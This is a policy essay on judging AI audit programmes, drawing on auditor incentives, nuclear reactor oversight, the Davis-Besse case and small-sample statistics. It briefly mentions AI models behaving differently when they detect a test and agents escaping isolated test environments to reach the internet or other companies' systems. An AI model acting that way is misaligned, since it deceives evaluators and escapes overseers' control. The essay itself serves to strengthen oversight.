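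Fixed thresholds also give developers little incentive to exceed them, even when every fix is real. If a regulator asks developers to fix 80% of findings within six months, a developer at 85% has little reason to hurry with the rest. It may also fear that a better result will bring a harder target next year. Soviet factory managers faced the same incentives. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan, but never 125%.

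### The company's influence over its auditor

The company under audit may distort an auditor's work even if no target does. Short and colleagues studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

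Fewer reported violations could also mean fewer actual ones. For example, a supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run. The randomised experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors is stronger evidence that the rules for choosing and paying auditors matter.

The result about returning auditors is a problem for embedded assessment, which depends on evaluators getting to know a company well. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on what they noticed last time and come to see things as the managers do. But if new evaluators come in for each assessment, they must learn a complicated system from scratch. Replacing part of the team each year would be a reasonable compromise.

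Researchers and legislators were still arguing in 2026 about how independent AI evaluators are. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Brundage and colleagues note that developers who share private information can heavily influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The signatories also want several groups to have the same access as a developer's own safety staff.

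Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. A report could reveal how to get past a safeguard, and outsiders with wide access could leak a valuable model. Auditors also make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, agree that many details should stay confidential and that companies need a formal chance to correct factual errors.

However, correcting an error is different from softening a conclusion. A developer could send its corrections in writing while the auditor keeps the final say over the text. A regulator should also be able to compare the published report with the original. Under the Illinois Act, even the Attorney General receives the redacted copy. A developer could redact an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, and the Attorney General would have to demand the full report to find out.

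Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the current system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, so not all developers oppose reform. Six AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost only 0.2% of the combined revenue of six companies at the Illinois threshold of $500 million each.

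A common fund would be less effective if developers could still choose their auditors or shut out the ones they disliked. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for the investigation at OpenAI but still worried that a harsh report would discourage future invitations. The fund should therefore assign the auditors too, and the law should require developers to admit them.

Companies may also avoid putting problems in writing. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and voluntarily suspended the programme. A rating based on recorded problems would have ranked it below a hospital that had kept quiet. Bevan and Hood warn that honest organisations may start gaming the measures once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

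In Illinois, an engineer's note about a broken safeguard could become evidence for a $1 million penalty, so a cautious lawyer might tell staff not to write such notes. Regulators could discourage this by excluding self-reported problems from any score and by punishing concealment more heavily than the original fault.

A developer can also keep its riskiest projects away from auditors. When New York State published death rates for heart surgery, critics argued that surgeons had a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. An AI developer could similarly describe a risky internal system as an experiment outside the audit. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

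### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to prevent these numbers from affecting anyone's pay, as Congress did for tax examiners. This removes the most direct reason to game them, but numbers with no consequences may not change behaviour at all. In an experiment in Wisconsin that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers published quality scores for one group of hospitals, sent scores privately to managers in a second group and gave a third group no scores. Hospitals with public scores made significantly greater efforts to improve than the others. They had not lost patients to competitors, but managers of those with poor scores worried about their reputations.

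Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a system that nobody had a reason to game would probably be too weak to improve anything, so the design has to include protection against gaming. For AI audits, it would be sensible to publish each developer's record on severe problems while paying individual auditors a salary that doesn't depend on any count.

Publishing the record would still tempt developers to exaggerate, so someone has to check it. In 2002 officials spot-checked 41 English hospital trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Random rechecks are useful even if most developers are honest, because many errors will be accidental.

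Whether rechecks deter dishonesty depends on the penalty:

**expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty if caught**

Suppose a developer would save $500,000 by falsely claiming to have fixed a problem. If an outside tester rechecks 20% of closed findings and always recognises a false claim, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to make cheating unprofitable. A fine of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, would deter only developers that stood to save less than $200,000. Bad publicity would add to the penalty. A regulator could also recheck every severe finding, which would raise the chance of detection for those findings to 100%.

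A regulator can make gaming harder without larger fines by changing the indicators. Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some details of an assessment secret until it is over, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. A regulator could publish a list of 12 measures and choose four at random after the year ends. A developer that prepared for only four of the 12 would, on average, be ready for about 1.3 of the four chosen.

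Changing the measures makes results from different years harder to compare, and a developer could reasonably complain if it did not know what the law expected. Keeping a few measures the same every year would reduce both problems. The regulator should also publish its standards in advance and vary only the systems and records it examines.

None of these remedies works well if the people who check the numbers want them to look good. Soviet supervisors often tolerated or even encouraged false reports because their own superiors judged them by the factories' figures. Bevan and Hood saw a milder version of this danger in England, where ministers benefited from good star ratings and nobody systematically audited the data behind them. They recommend regular audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation,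 and neither auditors nor developers would then grade their own performance.

A separate scoring body is the most useful of these remedies because it could carry out the others. It could choose which findings to recheck, vary the measures and judge whether a redaction was justified. Its main difficulty would be hiring, since few people understand frontier AI well enough and many of them work for developers or auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, but long ones would reduce the number of candidates further. The body could begin with a small team that tests five closed findings at each developer every year, or 30 in total if there are six developers.

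## Using incidents and severity grades to judge a programme

Audits are meant to reduce the harm AI systems do, but harm cannot be the only measure of an audit programme. The worst harms are so rare that counting them would reveal almost nothing about the programme for decades. Incidents are still useful evidence, because the numbers of audits, findings and fixes can all increase without making anyone safer, and a death or a stolen database is harder to fake than a closed finding.

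### What a clean record can show

If six developers go five years without a catastrophe, they have a clean record of 30 developer-years. Let *r* be the average number of catastrophes per developer per year. If catastrophes happen independently and *r* stays the same, the chance of a clean record is e^(−30*r*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a record this good would happen only 5% of the time:

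**e^(−30*r*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3 ÷ 30 = 10% a year**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of years observed. At a rate of 10% for each developer, the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of the six would be about 45% every year. Five years without a catastrophe are only just enough to rule out a higher rate. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years, or 50 years for six developers.

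A clean record is even less useful for judging the audits. If a programme halved the yearly rate from 2% to 1%, the chance of 30 clean developer-years would rise only from 55% to 74%. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the programme had halved the rate or done nothing would end up just 57% confident that it had worked. A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence, because one in 30 developer-years is compatible with a yearly rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%.

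The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but AI systems become more capable every year. If the rate doubled each year, most of the risk would fall in the last year or two, and the early years without incidents would provide little evidence about the current risk. The upper bound for the fifth year alone would then be about 26%, not 10%. Better safeguards could lower the rate, but nobody knows by how much.

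Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but the count depends on what share of them developers report. Imagine that developers have 40 incidents in one year and report a quarter of them, then have 20 the next year and report three quarters. Reports rise from 10 to 15 even though the number of incidents has halved. New laws that require developers to report incidents could easily have this effect. Reporting rules have less effect on counts of incidents that outsiders notice themselves, such as an attack on another company, so these deserve a separate count.

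### Choosing harms that are common enough to count

Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British police detective, offers a more practical version of the demand that regulators reduce harm. In *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), he argues that regulators should pick important, specific problems, fix them and tell the public what they achieved. A regulator following his method defines a problem precisely, decides how to measure it before acting, tries a remedy and changes it if the measure doesn't improve. The regulator then closes the project but keeps watching in case the problem returns.

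For example, an overseer might track how often AI agents reach the open internet during tests that are supposed to be isolated. If the count fell from 24 last year to six this year under the same monitoring, the overseer would have good evidence of progress. It would have better evidence that its own work was responsible if the drop came soon after developers made the changes it had asked for, and mainly at those developers.

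Sparrow thinks regulators should still count inspections and enforcement actions, but he treats these counts as measures of activity and ranks them below changes in companies' behaviour. He ranks reductions in harm highest. The main risk of his approach is that overseers will choose problems they can easily measure and reduce. For example, an overseer could cut escapes from test environments by three quarters while overlooking the theft of a dangerous model. A separate body should therefore review how the overseer chooses its problems.

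The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, lists Sparrow's book as further reading in its guide *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016). The guide warns against measuring only outcomes or only activities. Outcomes depend on the regulated companies and on outside events, so on their own they reveal little about whether the regulator made any difference. Measures of activity, if used alone, show little about whether the outcomes are any good.

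The National Audit Office's remedy is to map the links from each activity to its outputs, to intermediate outcomes and to the final objective. The regulator then marks how much influence it has over each link. In 2010 the office tried a similar exercise with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, scoring each of its performance measures from 1 to 3. A score of 1 meant that Ofcom had more influence over the measure than outside factors did, and 3 meant the reverse. For an AI audit programme, the number of audits completed would probably score 1, verified fixes 2 and catastrophes 3. An overseer deserves more blame for completing too few audits than for a catastrophe, even though catastrophes are what the public cares about.

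The National Audit Office also recommends combining "lag" indicators, which measure what has already happened, with "lead" indicators, which give early warning. For example, when British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance, customers often complained long after buying a policy, so the number of complaints was a poor guide to how much mis-selling was still going on. Lead indicators tend to measure inputs, such as spending on maintenance or staff training. An AI overseer could track the share of a developer's internal agents that its monitoring covers, or the number of unread alerts.

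The office warns that a regulator may reduce some risks while new ones appear, so that the total stays the same and the regulator's success is invisible. This applies especially well to AI, where a programme that kept the number of serious incidents steady while models became far more capable might be doing excellent work.

The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit*, which advises governments, opposes counting activity more firmly. It says that judging inspectors by the number of inspections or violations creates "perverse incentives", since inspectors then benefit when companies break the rules. It prefers measures of public well-being such as safety and health. Because these change slowly and are hard to attribute to inspectors, it accepts improvements in compliance as a proxy, particularly among high-risk companies.

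Compliance is a weaker proxy for safety in AI than in most of the fields the OECD considers. A factory that obeys a limit on lead emissions puts less lead in the air. But an AI developer in Illinois largely writes its own safety framework, so it could comply fully and still run large risks. The overseer therefore needs a way to connect a developer's problems to the harm they could cause.

### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

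The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has spent more than 25 years trying to make that connection. The last accident that damaged the core of an American commercial reactor was at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the NRC can't judge its work by counting such accidents. In 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes its main steps:

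1. Every three months, each plant's operator reports a set of performance indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, leaks from the cooling system and results of emergency drills. The NRC gives each indicator a colour: green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst.
2. NRC inspectors examine areas that the indicators don't cover well and check that the operator's figures are accurate.
3. Inspectors grade each finding with the same four colours, according to its effect on safety.
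4. The NRC enters the indicators and findings in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets one of five levels of response.
5. Inspectors also examine the plant's own system for finding and correcting problems.

For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem increased the yearly chance of core damage, which means serious overheating of the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the thresholds:

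| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

There is a parallel scale for large releases of radiation, and the NRC uses descriptions instead of probabilities for some subjects.

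The grade also depends on how long a problem lasted. If a pump stays broken all year and adds 6 in 100,000 to that year's chance of core damage, the finding is yellow. If the operator repairs it after a month, the added chance is a twelfth as large, or 5 in 1,000,000, and the finding is white. Operators that find problems quickly therefore get better grades.

These thresholds give the NRC a basis for its severity weights that AI auditors lack. A red finding adds at least 100 times as much risk as a green one, so one red finding is worse for a plant's safety than ten green ones, even though the count is lower.

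The thresholds for indicators are less exact. The NRC based the line between green and white on past performance, setting it at a level that 95% of reactors did better than, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The more serious thresholds mostly reflect risk, and the NRC left some of them out because it could not tie the indicators directly to risk data. AI overseers could also leave out thresholds that nobody can justify, since these may be worse than having none.

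The NRC responds more strongly as a plant's performance gets worse. A plant at the first level corrects its own problems and receives only the standard inspections. In 2016 the second reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, had too many unplanned shutdowns, which turned one of its indicators white. That moved it to the second level and brought an extra inspection, as the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* records. At the higher levels, senior officials become involved, and the NRC can order changes or suspend the plant's licence.

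Before 2000 the NRC relied more on fines. It often imposed them long after the violation, and they cost operators much less than the repairs did. The Action Matrix is faster and more predictable. If a plant stays at the third level for three years or more, the NRC must explain why in its yearly public letter and describe how the operator plans to improve (NRC, 2026). An AI programme could require the same explanation for any severe finding that stays open for more than six months.

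### Whether the process has made plants safer

*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper proposing fewer inspections, reviews the plants' record since 2000. It relies mainly on three measures: unplanned shutdowns, findings and indicators worse than green, and "accident sequence precursors", which are events or equipment faults that could have been a step towards core damage. The yearly number of precursors fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns have been about half as common since 2020 as they were in the first five years. The average yearly number of findings worse than green was about 70% lower from 2015 than in the previous 15 years.

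Counting precursors is a good compromise between counting findings and counting accidents. Precursors are common enough to show a trend, and the NRC's criteria for identifying them have stayed fairly consistent. They also have a known connection to the accident to be prevented, which a count of all findings lacks.

The NRC's staff gave less weight to green findings. The number of these findings had changed partly because inspectors changed how they separated them from minor problems, which they don't count. The NRC's regional offices also made this distinction differently. The gap between them peaked in 2013, and retraining later narrowed it.

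The staff's data also distinguish self-revealing problems, which disrupt a plant, from those that inspectors have to discover. Over the past 20 years, the number of self-revealing problems graded green fell by 25% to 50%, depending on the years compared. The number that inspectors discovered varied much more, partly with how strictly they applied the rule. AI auditors could record which of their findings had already caused trouble. If the number of such findings fell while auditors kept looking just as hard, the improvement would probably be real.

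These trends don't prove that oversight made the plants safer. Operators also improved maintenance and added backup equipment, and there was no group of similar plants without inspectors to compare them with. Backup equipment improves the grades directly, because the failure of one pump matters less when another can take over. In security, the NRC changed how it set some thresholds, which accounts for part of the fall in serious findings.

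The NRC's staff also had a political reason to emphasise good news in the review, because Congress and the president had told the agency to reduce burdens on the industry. The staff admit that they can't calculate exactly how many inspection hours the trends justify. Even so, the commissioners approved most of the plan. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut in standard inspection hours at 38%, including changes to security inspections that were still only proposed in March.

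Other changes in 2026 will make the record harder to interpret. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 26 January, a combination of white findings or indicators no longer triggers a third-level response. White findings that a plant discovers itself no longer count in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still follow them up. Both changes could improve plants' ratings without making any plant safer, though the second sensibly rewards honesty.

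Those ratings were already high at the end of 2025, when 90 of the 95 reactors were at the first level and five at the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC could keep the trend meaningful by publishing ratings under both the old and the new rules for a few years.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

The Reactor Oversight Process was less than two years old when it missed one of the most dangerous faults in American nuclear history. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity more than six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel. At the deepest point, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

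Nobody was hurt, so a count of accidents would have shown nothing wrong. The plant's performance indicators had been green. One measured leaks from the cooling system, but this leak was too small to change the indicator's colour.

The plant's staff had seen the symptoms for years. They cleaned acid deposits off air coolers and repeatedly replaced filters clogged with rust, but did not trace either problem to the reactor's lid. Counting each of these jobs as a fix would have given the plant a good record of fixing problems while the most serious one got worse.

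GAO concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had also known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The NRC thought well of the plant's owner, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. Because similar reactors had cracked nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order in late 2001 that would have shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but they then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

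The grading system worked once workers had found the cavity. In 2003 the NRC graded the finding red, its most serious grade. It later estimated that the damage and related faults had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year, roughly 60 times the red threshold. The plant stayed shut for two years under special oversight, and in 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time.

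The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on indicators and good reputations, but not against grading findings by risk, since a problem can't be graded until someone finds it. For AI, this is a reason to inspect the most important safeguards directly at every developer, even one with an excellent record, and to test whether auditors find planted problems.

Afterwards, the NRC ordered operators to inspect the lids of their reactor vessels regularly and told its own inspectors to pay more attention to recurring problems. In 2006 it revised the oversight process to take more account of safety culture, including whether employees feel free to raise concerns. These changes dealt with both the fault and some of the reasons people had missed it.

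The NRC is shrinking its inspections of how plants correct their own problems. Its staff had wanted to send a special team only in response to trouble at a plant. The commissioners kept the team's regular visits but changed them to once every three years and limited them to the plant's system for correcting problems (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 25 March 2026). The team shrinks from four people to two (Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*). A procedure dated 1 September allows 64 to 81 hours for each visit (NRC, 2026).

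The commissioners were right to keep regular visits. A team that went only to plants with known trouble would not have gone to Davis-Besse while the plant's indicators were green. Inspectors who work at each plant will still follow up selected problems every year, but it won't be clear for some time whether the smaller teams are enough. The commissioners have ordered a review of the combined effects of the changes and said the NRC can increase inspections again if safety declines.

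### Grading AI problems by how close they came to disaster

AI auditors can't copy the NRC's colour grades directly, because nobody can calculate how much a faulty monitoring system adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of how a reactor can fail and long records of how often pumps and valves break. AI developers have neither, so an honest description in words would be better than a falsely precise figure such as "3 in 100,000".

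A simpler grade could depend on how many working safeguards remained between the problem and serious harm. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails at the first barrier would get the lowest grade. One that gets past every barrier but the last would get a much higher grade, even if it does no damage. These near misses would be the closest equivalent to the NRC's precursors. The attack on Hugging Face would rank above them because agents reached another company's systems.

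When assigning this grade, auditors should count two safeguards as one if they may fail together, for example because both rely on the same AI model to recognise dangerous behaviour. Auditors can't count safeguards against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the grades would be most reliable for familiar dangers.

Grading must also be faster than it is in nuclear power. The NRC aims to settle the final colour grade of a potentially serious finding within 255 days of identifying it. By then an AI developer could have replaced the model. A provisional grade within a week, with a fuller review later, would be more useful, as long as the auditor published any change to the grade and the reason for it.

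### Proposals for overseeing AI audits

Several proposals would supply the information such a system needs. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent research into the number and quality of audits, and to publish the results. This could start without a new law. But the audited companies would help pay for the research, so they should not choose the researchers.

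A permanent overseer would have more authority. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with governments giving final approval to its standards. This arrangement is meant to give the body public authority while letting it update its methods as quickly as the industry changes. A separate scheme would accredit auditors by level and speciality, so that an expert in cybersecurity would not automatically qualify to judge whether a model deceives its developers.

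This overseer's own performance would also need to be measured, or the same problem would recur with the overseer. The NRC grades its oversight programme each year using colour-coded measures. It reported that its 2025 measure for keeping inspectors at plants was yellow because seven local offices fell below 90% of their intended staff. An overseer of AI auditors could publish its staff vacancies, how often its reviewers disagree, and how many planted problems they find.

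Charnock and colleagues propose quarterly public reports and published follow-up by developers, which would let others check the overseer's conclusions. Evaluators would also state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. Outsiders could use these reports to follow a severe problem from one quarter to the next, which they can't do with a yearly total.

Charnock and colleagues also propose levels of response similar to the NRC's. A senior employee at the developer would be accountable for dealing with the findings. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the system matures, the worst cases would go to a government agency if nobody else had dealt with them. These steps would work better with deadlines. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could escalate their response in steps, but they were slow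 to do so.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that a test task resembles the real danger, and that testers have found everything a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, but auditors could at least use an honest list of them to decide what to examine.

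Audits that test specific claims would also be less limited by the rarity of incidents. For example, a claim might be that a monitoring system catches at least 99% of agents' attempts to reach the open internet. If auditors make 300 varied attempts and the system catches all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, by the rule of three. Auditors might finish those attempts in a few days, whereas six developers would need 50 years to accumulate 300 developer-years.

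The result applies only to attempts like the ones the auditors made, and real agents may be more inventive. It also expires, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer gave its agents a new tool, the claim about monitoring would count as untested again. A programme could then publish the share of each developer's main safety claims that have passed an outside test and are still valid. This share would fall whenever a developer changed its systems faster than auditors could test them, and an overseer should worry when that happens.

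### Comparing two programmes

The measures can give opposite results. Two hypothetical programmes, A and B, each cover six developers for a year. A completes 40 audits and B completes eight. Outside testers plant ten equally difficult, severe problems in each programme's audits.

| Measure | A | B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits completed | 40 | 8 | A |
| Findings | 120 | 30 | A |
| Findings closed | 110 | 18 | A |
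| Closure rate | 92% | 60% | A |
| Severe findings | 6 | 12 | B |
| Severe findings per audit | 0.15 | 1.5 | B |
| Severe fixes verified | 1 | 9 | B |
| Share of severe findings with a verified fix | 17% | 75% | B |
| Planted problems found | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | B |

A would do better than B on any scorecard that used only audits, findings and closures, but B is ahead on every measure that accounts for severity or for what auditors miss.

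A's closure rate does not show how many of its severe findings were closed. A recorded 114 minor findings and closed 110 findings in total, so it could have closed all of its severe findings or none of them. B's closure rate is lower, but it verified fixes for nine of its 12 severe findings, so at most three are still open.

The planted problems give a rough estimate of how many problems each programme missed. If A's auditors find 20% of severe problems, their six severe findings imply a total of about 30. The same method gives a total of about 17 for B, which had 12 severe findings. On these estimates, A has verified fixes for about 3% of the severe problems at its developers, and B for about 53%.

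These estimates are far too uncertain to show whether A's developers are much more dangerous than B's or slightly safer. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 3% to 56% for A and from 35% to 93% for B. A's developers could therefore have anywhere from 11 to more than 200 severe problems, and B's from 13 to 34.

The evidence that B's auditors are better at finding severe problems is stronger, but not conclusive. If the two programmes had the same detection rate, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. For verified fixes, the figure is about 4%, but that comparison is also weakened because an unverified fix may still work. A might have fixed all six of its severe problems and paid for only one outside test.

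The totals also depend on choices that the table doesn't show. B's auditors may grade more harshly, and half of their severe findings might count as minor under A's rules. B may also have chosen its eight audits because those systems looked dangerous, which would tend to raise the number of severe problems found per audit. A's 40 audits might cover systems that B never examined, and B's results would not include any severe problems in those systems.

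Incidents would not settle the question soon. If both groups of developers were equally risky, a single serious incident the next year would have a 50% chance of happening at a developer under B, though newspapers might then reasonably ask what B's auditors had missed.

More testing would help sooner than waiting for incidents. If testers planted 50 problems in each programme and the detection rates stayed at 20% and 70%, the confidence intervals would narrow to about 10% to 34% for A and 55% to 82% for B. The same graders could also score both programmes' findings without knowing which programme each came from. Outside testers could check the five severe findings at A that have no verified fix.
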